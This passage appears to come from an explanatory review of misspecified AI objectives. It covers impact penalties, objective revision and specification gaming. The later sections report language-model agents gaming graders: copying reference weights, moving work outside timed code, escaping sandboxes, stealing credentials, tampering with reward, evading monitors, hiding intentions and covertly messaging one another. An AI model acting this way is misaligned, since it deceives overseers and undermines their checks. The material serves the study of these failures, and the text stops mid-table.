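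They reject replacing the list with one overall score because a single number compresses everything the designer cares about. But true value is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would leave the town at (5, 5, 5, 5). The difficulty is that nobody knows how to compute true value.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the length of the list as the number of bits of information a designer must supply to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent. Under the paper's conditions, that number is impractically large for any objective based only on outcomes, whether someone writes it by hand or a model learns it from data. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Random changes would do little damage, because getting a change accepted takes considerable skill, so the danger comes from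 an agent that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective.

A designer who lists every attribute must still weight them correctly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. If the data centre's reward counted output four times as heavily as each of the other three attributes, the agent would end at about (9.2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3). The true value there is 16.1, which is lower than at the start.

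Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible states are bounded, the worst such proxy can lead to any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In the example, these states include (10, 0, 0, 0), where the town has nothing. They show only that such proxies exist, not how often training would produce one. A designer who gets the weights roughly right will do much better than this worst case.

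### Keeping the unlisted attributes fixed

The simplest remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to forbid the agent to change anything its objective doesn't mention. The proxy is then true value with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their present levels, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. From (2, 5, 5, 5), the agent would raise output to 5 and stop at the best possible state.

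It wouldn't always do so well. If groundwater and air had started at 3, they would stay there while output and electricity rose to 6.4. The total would be 18.8, which is good for the town but short of 20.

The agent must leave unchanged many things that nobody has named. A designer who could measure all of them could have included them in the objective. Impact penalties are meant to avoid this problem by penalizing the agent for changing the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect them to remain hard to get right.

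### Revising the list before it is too late

The other remedy is to let the designer check the state of the world at regular intervals and then change the proxy, leave it alone or switch the agent off. This gives no guarantee against the worst possible agent, which could ruin the aquifer to produce slightly more output while its proxy still rose. The only safe choice would be to switch that agent off immediately, which would gain the designer nothing.

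Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient agent, one that takes from attributes outside its objective only what it needs to raise those in it. The designer lists the J attributes that people care about most at the moment, which are those with the highest sensitivity. As long as the world stays close to its present state, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in true value. When the world has moved too far for that to hold, the designer makes a new list.

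Suppose the designer arrives when the town is at (7, 7, 1, 1). Groundwater and air now have the highest sensitivities, so the designer rewards those two and drops the others. Suppose also that the agent moves the world one unit of distance a day along the edge of what is possible.

| Days until the next review | Output and electricity, each | Groundwater and clean air, each | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
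| 0 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 |
| 13 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 15.8 |

If the designer returns within a week, the town is in excellent condition, but by day 13 it has full wells and a blackout and is worse off than before the revision. The guarantee holds only while the agent's speed multiplied by the time between reviews stays within the range where the current list is good. If the agent worked ten times as fast, it would pass the best state in about 15 hours and do net harm in less than a day and a half. A faster agent therefore needs more frequent reviews or a limit on how fast it may act.

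More frequent reviews may not be enough. If pumping takes a month to show up in people's wells, a weekly inspection will miss the damage, so the agent must act slowly enough that a month of unseen change is safe. Some damage also can't be undone. In the model, the agent refills the aquifer as soon as its reward changes, but real ground can compact when the water leaves it and then permanently hold less.

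Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each review the designer lists the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds everything else fixed. The designer could first pair output with groundwater, which changes (7, 7, 1, 1) to (5, 7, 5, 1) and gives a true value of 18. Pairing electricity with air then leads to (5, 5, 5, 5).

The proof is in the paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020). True value never falls, so it must settle. It can't settle while any of the allowance is unused, or while two attributes have different sensitivities, because a trade between them would raise it. If the attributes have diminishing returns and rising costs, it can settle only in the states where it is highest.

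Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute at some point, along with its effect on true value, and a designer who had to use a proxy is unlikely to have those measurements. He suggests a less demanding version in which the designer knows only whether life in the town is getting better or worse, and stops the agent when it gets worse. This version isn't guaranteed to find the best state, or even to improve on the present one. It can also be hard to judge whether life is improving because of the agent, since a drought could make a helpful agent look harmful and a wet year could hide the damage an agent does.

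### What the model takes for granted

The allowance in the model is fixed, so once the agent has used up the slack, it can improve one attribute only at the expense of another. Real agents can also raise the limit by finding better cooling methods or building new power stations. If they raised the limit on the squares from 100 to 145, the final state would be worth as much as the starting one, and any further growth would leave the town better off, as measured by the simple sum. But none of the growth would go to groundwater or air. The first theorem holds for an allowance of any size, so if water is essential, the town would still lose something it needs, however rich it became.

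The model also assumes that preserving an unmentioned attribute always uses up some of the allowance. But the operator of a data centre that needs the aquifer for cooling has a reason to make it last. That would protect some groundwater, though only as much as the servers need, and perhaps at a depth that household wells don't reach.

Another NeurIPS reviewer called it unjustified to assume that true value rises with every attribute. Indeed, more groundwater does not help someone with a flooded cellar. However, Neth shows that the first theorem needs this assumption only for the proxy, so an agent would drain the aquifer whether or not the town started with too much water.

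Revision also works only if the agent accepts it. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the agent's proxy is 14, and moving the town to its best state would lower it to 10. Under its current objective, the agent therefore has a reason to prevent the review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that designers must stop an agent from hindering revision, but in their model the agent simply adopts the new objective.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out what a model would need to test the argument that extreme optimisation of almost any goal would kill everyone. Among other things, it must include at least one way for an agent to get around its restrictions, such as acting through other people, copying itself or tampering with safeguards it can reach. The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cannot reach its off switch, so their results show what revising the objective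 can achieve when it works, but not whether a capable agent would allow the revision.

Kovarik and colleagues add that repeated revision can itself become a target. Someone who keeps training an AI on human feedback is in effect rewarding it for long-term human approval. For example, a data-centre agent that expected monthly inspections might learn to refill the inspectors' test well the night before each one.

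## Measuring an AI's effect on human resources: baselines and penalties

Fixing every unmentioned attribute would prevent the loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An *impact penalty* is more flexible, because it only charges the agent for changing the world, and the agent can still make a change that is worth the charge. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

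r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task and s is the present state of the world. The *baseline* s′ is the state that s is compared with, the *deviation measure* d gives the distance between s and s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. In one of their examples, an agent can easily walk around a vase, so even a small penalty should stop it from knocking the vase over. The agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but a high enough reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty.

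The data centre's metered penalty has the same form. Its d is the metered draw, and its baseline is a site that draws nothing. A more general d might also cover the borehole.

### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested several penalties in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares. The agent couldn't see the score that reflected the designer's real preferences, but the researchers used that score to choose the best β for each penalty. No real designer could do that, so the results show every penalty at its best.

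The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, agents under two of the three deviation measures took the dish off the belt so that the person couldn't eat it, because eating it would have changed the world permanently. This behaviour is called *interference*. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone.

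The *inaction* baseline is what the world would be like now if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in this baseline too, so the agent has no reason to take it. But this baseline fails a different test, in which the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase is broken in the baseline and every moment it stays intact counts as a deviation. This behavior is called *offsetting*. The agent again did well when there was no penalty.

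The data-centre agent could do the same. Suppose it earns a single reward of 50 for repairing a burst main that has left a street without water. In the inaction baseline, the street never gets its water back. If the agent is penalised 3 a day for the difference, the penalties will exceed the reward within 17 days. The agent can stop them by breaking the main again, so it has an incentive to do so.

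The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues take from work led by Alexander Turner, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in its last step only. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline includes an intact vase. The agent is therefore penalized for the change once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the change.

A reservoir example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the reservoir starts with 100 units and no rain falls for ten days. The town uses 4 units a day and the site uses 2, which leaves 40. Let d be how far the level is below the baseline.

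| Baseline | Baseline level on day 10 | Deviation | Deviation if the agent shut the town's main on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Inaction | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 42 | 2 | 2 |

If the baseline is the starting state, an AI rewarded for keeping the reservoir full has a strong reason to stop people drinking from it. The inaction baseline doesn't penalize the agent for what people drink. The agent then has a reason to close the town's main only because the site itself uses water, and each unit withheld from the town offsets a unit the site uses. The stepwise baseline removes most of this incentive, because by day 10 the closed main is part of the baseline. For the same reason, though, it doesn't penalize the agent for leaving the main closed.

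Part of the trouble is that this d looks only at the reservoir and ignores the dry taps.

### Measuring the deviation

General deviation measures compare whole states of the world. The ones that Krakovna and colleagues tested start from reachability, which is how easily the agent could get from one state, x, to another, y:

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent takes two steps, R is 0.81. If γ is 1, R is the probability that the agent can ever reach y, and only irreversible changes count.

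*Unreachability* asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline:

1 − R(s; s′)

*Relative reachability* asks how much harder it has become to reach each possible state x, and averages over all of them:

average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

*Attainable utility* replaces states with a set of reward functions. V is the most that the agent could earn from a given state under one of these functions, and the measure is

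average over reward functions of |V(s′) − V(s)|

The problem with unreachability is that it hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Suppose the town has ten wells, each either working or ruined, and heavy pumping ruins a well permanently. There are 1,024 possible states. The agent could reach all of them from the baseline, where every well works, but after ruining one well it can reach only the 512 in which that well is ruined. In the table, γ is 1 for the two reachability measures, and attainable utility uses one reward function per well, scaled so that a working well is worth 1.

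| Wells ruined | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

The unreachability penalty is the same whether an agent ruins one well or all ten, so an agent that has to ruin one has no incentive to spare the rest. Relative reachability is better, but the first well still adds more to the penalty than the other nine together. Attainable utility adds the same penalty for each well, but only because the reward functions in this example happen to include the wells. A designer who forgot about wells might choose functions that leave them out. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but this requires some of the work that a general measure was supposed to avoid.

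In the third of their main tests, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. Both moves are irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The results for the three tests were:

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: leave the dish on the belt | Only unreachability passes | All pass | All pass |
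| Vase: leave it off the belt | All pass | Five of eight versions fail | All pass |
| Box: keep it out of the corner | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails |

Unreachability passes the sushi test by accident, because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. The eight versions in the vase test differ in discounting and in whether they count gains as well as losses. Two pass because they penalize only irreversible losses, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible. The remaining version gave mixed results.

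Relative reachability and attainable utility therefore pass all three tests with the stepwise baseline. This is encouraging, but the tests are tiny, and the researchers designed two of them to show the failures that the stepwise baseline avoids. In a further test, the agent could disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the two measures counted only losses, but not when they also counted gains. However, counting gains also discourages the agent from improving anything.

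### What happens when the world keeps changing

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests a penalty in a much more dynamic environment based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid come to life or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns lie nearby, and in some levels "spawners" keep producing new yellow ones. Neither colour affects the reward, so damaging either is a side effect.

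The penalty charged the agent β for every cell that differed from its starting state. These are the results for removing patterns in levels with spawners:

| β | Task performance | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

An agent that did nothing would get a yellow score of about 0.1, because the spawners are random. The unpenalised agent scored close to this, so it left the yellow patterns almost untouched. At β = 0.5, the agent destroyed newly formed patterns to bring the grid closer to its starting state, and green damage barely fell. When β was high enough to end this destruction, the agent no longer did its task.

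This is the sushi failure on a larger scale, and Wainwright and Eckersley expected their simple penalty to do badly in changing environments. A town also keeps changing, so an agent penalized for every difference from the day it was installed would have a reason to stop new homes from connecting to the water main.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They gave the agent a bonus for the possible future tasks it could still complete, where each task is to reach some state of the world. On its own, this bonus made interference worse, because once a person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer complete any future task that involves it.

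They therefore compared the agent with an imaginary one that had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. If the world is deterministic, meaning that actions have no random effects, the credit for each task becomes

min(V(s), V(s′))

V is now the value of the best attempt at that task. In the dry spell, a full reservoir is impossible to achieve in the baseline because people have drunk some of the water. V(s′) is therefore zero for any task that needs a full reservoir, so the agent can't earn credit by keeping the water from people.

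In the sushi test, the agent interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. Another version used a small neural network to estimate the values and could handle larger worlds. It interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it, but was less reliable at avoiding other side effects. In a puzzle with three boxes, it averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

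Under the paper's formal definition, a bonus creates an incentive to interfere if an agent with no task could collect a larger bonus by departing from the baseline policy than by following it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their bonus creates no such incentive in a deterministic world. The proof doesn't extend to random worlds, and it covers only agents with no task. The agent in the reservoir example shut the town's main to hide its own draw, which an agent with no draw would not have needed to do.

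### Scoring what people are able to do

All these measures count what the agent could still bring about. Suppose the data-centre agent pumps the aquifer into its own tanks and keeps the valve shut. It could put the water back at any time, so if γ is 1, relative reachability records no loss, even though people have nothing to drink.

An alternative is to score what people can do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power by the range of goals that person could achieve. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability V that the person would achieve it if they wanted to, given their habits, their mistakes and what other people are likely to do. Then

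X = sum of V² over all possible goals

power = log₂ X

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2, which is one bit of power. If the choice is between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, X is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and the person has no power. Squaring V makes a reliable tap worth more than an unreliable one. The AI never has to work out which goal a person has, so the designer doesn't need a list of what people need.

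The score adds up 1/X for everyone, and a lower total is better. This protects those who have least. If two people each have an X of 2, no gain to one can make up for cutting the other to 1, because the total would rise from 1 to more than 1.

That protection can fail when several other people gain. With three households at X = 2, the total of 1/X is 1.5. Cutting one household to 1 and raising the other two to 8 lowers the total to 1.25, so the agent would take away the first household's last choice. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the general condition. If the score uses 1/X to the power ξ (xi), the agent won't take a person's last bit to benefit up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also have one bit each (X = 2). Protecting everyone's last bit in a town of 10,000 such people would require ξ to be at least 13.3, and the earlier paper sets it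 at 1.

In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a simulated person was stuck behind a locked door in a gridworld, and the AI had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. A penalty for changing things would discourage this kind of help.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI might exploit the score. It could give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would leave them worse off. For instance, the data-centre agent might tell everyone that their neighbours are not hoarding water, to prevent a rush on the supply. An AI might also make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it is helping. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help, and it might disable a pause button if people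 depended on it heavily. The score also relies on the AI's own model of the world, which could drift towards "convenient" errors about what people can do.

An agent can also exploit a measure that counts goals. Suppose it stops households from watering their gardens, which takes one bit of power from each, and offers them 1,024 colour schemes for the water company's app. The colour schemes add ten bits per household, as long as people can find the one they want, so the score goes up. The score would fall in a lethal shortage, because dead people can't achieve anything, but it can't reflect that a garden matters more than a colour scheme. Giving important goals more weight would fix this example, but someone would have to know which goals are important.

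The result also depends on whose power the agent counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's control over a gridworld shared with a bystander. They measured control by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. The bystander had less control than with a reference assistant, such as one acting at random, in 27–96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. An agent that serves only the data centre's owner could similarly reduce the town's control. Heitzig and Potham include everyone in the total, but admit that in very large settings it may be hard to decide who counts as a person.

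### Penalties and hard limits

A designer could also set a hard limit on the agent's impact. Krakovna and colleagues think hard limits work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too rigid as a general rule. For example, an agent that must always be able to restore the starting state can never make an omelette, even for hungry people, because it cannot unbreak the eggs.

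The two methods are closely related. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the weight of a penalty acts as a Lagrange multiplier, so a suitable weight would lead an agent to choose to stay within a given limit. Suppose the data centre can produce an output of 20√w from w units of water. With a penalty weight of β = 2, the agent maximises 20√w − 2w by drawing 25 units. A hard limit of 25 units would give the same result.

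The penalty and the hard limit produce different results when circumstances change. If the jobs double in value, the agent under the penalty will draw 100 units, while the hard limit will keep the draw at 25. The designer would have to raise β to 4 to bring the penalized agent back to 25. A limit is therefore better when the town can't do without the water, and a penalty is better when an occasional large draw would be worth it.

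A limit can also be impossible to keep. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that people's long-term power never falls, but a drought might reduce it whatever the agent did. A limit on mains water also does not protect the borehole. An agent that ran out of its allowance halfway through a job would be in much the same position as the agents that took forbidden shortcuts when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure.

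### Problems that remain open

Lindner and colleagues reviewed the problems with impact penalties that remained unsolved by 2021. One is that doing nothing may be dangerous. If an AI is driving a car on a motorway, a baseline in which it stops steering leads to a crash, and almost anything looks harmless by comparison. If the data-centre agent also ran the pumps that supply the town, the stepwise baseline would not penalise it for letting the taps run dry, because they would have run dry if it had done nothing. A designer could write a safe default policy to use as the baseline instead, but this takes expert knowledge and isn't always possible.

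Offsetting is hard to deal with because some of it is desirable. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise baseline handles delayed effects by predicting what will follow from each action if the agent then does nothing. It therefore penalizes the agent for the broken vase when the door opens, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. An agent that opened a borehole valve to fill a tank would likewise have no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start, which gives it a reason to close the door. They also recommend rewarding it for as long as the task stays completed, so that it doesn't undo its work.

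Lindner and colleagues object that a continuing reward might be large enough to outweigh the penalty for later damage, and that it gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. It also doesn't suit a job with no end point, such as running a data centre. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the steps it took along the way, which it may undo. They admit it is unclear how to do this for tasks with no final goal.

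The predictions can also be wrong if they are based on the agent doing nothing after its next action. The agent then cannot plan a landing when it jumps, and opening a valve for ten minutes has the same predicted effects as leaving it open forever.

A general measure also treats harmless and harmful changes alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It will prefer a reaction that gives off a little poison to one that gives off a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the AI will shut the plant down before switching to the reaction that releases oxygen. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction. In a chaotic world, almost any action will change next month's weather, and an agent that can foresee this may conclude that it should do nothing. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes,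 instead of two exact histories, might help. *SafeLife* similarly scores agents by comparing average patterns over 1,000 time steps, but it uses this score only for testing.

The range of useful values for the penalty weight β can be narrow. Suppose the data centre has one plan with an output of 100 and an impact of 45, and a gentler plan with an output of 48 and an impact of 20. The agent will choose the gentler plan only if β is between 2.08 and 2.4. A cautious designer might start with a high β and lower it by 0.5 at a time. At 2.5 the agent does nothing, and at 2.0 it chooses the more damaging plan.

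### Side effects in language-model agents

Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the agent should ask a person. Some tests of language models have discouraged asking. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models operate software tools, checks only the final state of a simulated service, and its scripted user never answers questions, so a model that asks before deleting something fails. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) added a user who answers and a program that counts destructive actions nobody requested. When they rescored 11 open models, the leader lost 14.5 points, although the ranking hardly changed.

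They also added hints about each function's effects to its documentation, but found no measurable change in any of the eight models. Reminders worked better in *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026), a set of time-travel puzzles in which reading a record can make it impossible to change what the record shows. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of episodes, but in only 1% when every record carried a warning that reading it could rule out some changes. The model could work out the consequence but often didn't do so before acting. An impact penalty would have little influence on an agent that doesn't check what its actions will rule out.

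Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent caused side effects the user hadn't authorised, such as changing the wrong item or writing to the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. Models with similar success rates differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they caused these side effects, so a designer can't judge an agent's side effects from its success rate.

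These studies have made side effects much easier to measure in the kind of agent that companies now use, but they have done less to address the problems that Lindner and colleagues describe. Huang and colleagues separate harmful effects from harmless ones by writing a rule for each task about what the user has authorised. This is practical for an inbox, where the possible actions are few and well understood. But impact penalties were meant to protect things that nobody had thought to write a rule about, such as the borehole.

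## Specification gaming observed in trained AI systems

Trained AI systems have exploited many gaps in their objectives. One of the best-known cases comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a reinforcement learning agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, timing its turns to hit each target as it returned. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

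Anyone who watched the boat could see that something was wrong. But OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability, and someone who saw only the scores would have thought the company had built an excellent racer. The data centre's designer is closer to the person who saw only the scores, because the designer sees meter readings and not the water table.

By 2020, researchers at DeepMind had collected about 60 examples of such behaviour. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discuss several of them, including these two:

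| Intended aim | Rewarded measure | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a red Lego block on a blue one | Height of the red block's bottom face | Flipped the red block upside down |
| Grasp an object | Approval of a person watching through a camera | Held its hand between the camera and the object |

The designers of the Lego task could try to repair it by also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to miss one of these conditions, and the designers had already left out both.

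The grasping hand shows that human feedback is also a proxy when the judge has a limited view. OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy for the boat, and thought that a very small amount might have stopped the circling. That is probably true of a boat in plain view. But the person judging the hand could see only what the camera showed, so the agent could appear to grasp the object without doing so.

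In another case, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter outside simulators too, because the underlying cause is an assumption the designer didn't notice making. They also expect careful design to become more important as algorithms improve, since a strong learner may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

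### Beating the clock

The boat and the robots found their exploits by trial and error, but a language-model agent can often read its scoring program and can work out an exploit before trying anything.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were gaming its tests. One task was to speed up a program that further trains a language model, while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) close to those of a reference copy. The scoring program timed the run and compared the weights, so an agent could score very well by copying the reference weights instead of training the model. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent attempt to repeat the test, METR found gaming in almost 100% of runs of this task.

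Asking the models to stop did little. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's results for several versions of a prompt:

| What METR added to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

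The table doesn't give the number of runs, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to ending the behaviour. Separate, smaller tests in *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* gave a similar result for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. It gamed by far the most of the five models and often did so despite instructions not to.

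*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task that rewarded faster training code. The model found that the scoring program called one function outside the timed period. It moved all the relevant computation into that function, leaving only a simple lookup in the timed period. The score improved greatly, although the training code was no faster.

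The same thing can happen whenever a measure covers only part of a cost:

total cost = cost inside the measured part + cost outside it

An agent can reduce the measured cost by saving something or by moving it. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes.

| Change to the job | Minutes on the clock | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Better code | 40 | 40 |
| Work moved to before the clock starts | 1 | 61 |

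The last row scores as a sixtyfold speed-up, even though the job takes longer than before. Just as the clock doesn't count work done outside the timed period, a water meter doesn't count water from the borehole or the contractor next door. Moving work or water use outside the measured part can be much easier than reducing it. Better code needs a new idea, and there is a limit to how fast a computation can run, but an agent can move nearly all of the computation out of the timed period.

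Shifting resource use without reducing it can be a good solution or a form of gaming, depending on the designer's purpose. Preparing part of an answer in advance is good engineering if the aim is to shorten a customer's wait, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to save computing power. Similarly, an agent that fills a tank at night helps a town with low water pressure during the day, but not a town whose aquifer is running dry.

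*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models also exploited the scoring system when the task was difficult but possible, in this case speeding up realistic software.

### Work that uses no water

In METR's training task, the agents that copied the reference weights gamed two measures at once, because they produced what looked like the right result and took almost no time. The data-centre agent could also game its reward this way by sending customers yesterday's results again, if the program that measures output only counts finished jobs.

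| Plan | Measured output | Metered draw | R at β = 0 | R at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full load, mains water | 100 | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| Full load, mostly borehole water | 100 | 5 | 100 | 90 |
| Yesterday's results again | 100 | 1 | 100 | 98 |

Fake results would earn the agent no more than real ones if there were no resource penalty, but the penalty makes faking them the best plan because fake work needs hardly any cooling. A penalty on resources therefore gives an agent a new reason to game the output measure too, so a designer who adds one should check the output more carefully.

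This exploit would benefit the town, which would keep its water, but not the company. The company would presumably remove the penalty or the agent once its customers complained.

### What else a model learns

Training reinforces whatever scores well, including habits that nobody meant to reward. Rogero recounts a harmless case from 2026. OpenAI had built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, and the habit spread when OpenAI used their answers to train further models.

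In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to reward hack during training. According to Rogero's summary, these models also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, which are quite different from cheating on a programming task. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked the model only by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved.

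Some of the same researchers later tried this on a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a training run by a company that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

The model then took simulated security tests. It broke out of its sandbox, stole login details and attacked outside companies' systems to get the answer key, even after describing one target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

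When a test had no obvious grader, however, the model seemed well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. The 2025 study did find sabotage, which suggests that what a model learns from gaming depends on details of its training that nobody fully understands yet.

If the result carries over, an agent trained at sites where gaming the meter increased its reward would be hard to identify. It might give excellent answers about the town's right to water and behave well at any site without a meter, but look for loopholes wherever a meter determined its reward.

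A real incident makes the simulated attacks harder to dismiss. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. For more than two months before that, the models had been exploiting an internal OpenAI system to pass messages to one another, and had later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed. The company closed the gaps and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to such incidents.

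These exploits differ from ROME's cryptocurrency mining, which had no clear connection to its tasks. The motive for stealing an answer key is much easier to infer, because the key raises a test score.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

The most promising remedy from the 2025 study is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that it may use the exploit. Using the exploit then counts as following instructions, so training no longer teaches the model that ignoring what people want earns reward. After training, the developer removes the instruction.

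Anthropic's researchers described the technique separately in 2025, after testing it in four settings where models learned from examples of bad behaviour. The models picked up less of that behaviour, with little loss of the abilities the training was meant to teach. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied the technique to reinforcement learning with two small models, which solved arithmetic puzzles and could also alter the program that checked their answers. The models exploited this loophole in nearly 100% of training runs with the extra instruction, but almost never did so at test time without it.

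The technique solves only part of the designer's problem, because a model that games nearly every training task gets little practice at doing the work honestly. If the data centre's designer told the agent in training to lower the meter reading by any means, the agent might not become deceitful, but it would spend its training learning about boreholes and contractors, and very little about saving water. The technique limits the harm that a bad measure does to the agent's character, but it doesn't improve the measure. Rogero adds that nobody understands well why the technique works, that later research has found gaps in it, and that its developers recommend it as one defence among several.

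Another defence is to monitor the model's reasoning. Kunvar Thaman, who built a benchmark for reward hacking, found that models spelled out a justification in 72% of the episodes where they gamed a task, often presenting the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. A monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching those episodes. But if a developer trains the model to avoid being flagged, the monitor's verdict becomes another target. Rogero cites OpenAI research in which models trained this way learned to hide their intentions and continued gaming.

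### Whether better models game less

Recent figures vary enormously, mostly because they count different things.

| Model and setting | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
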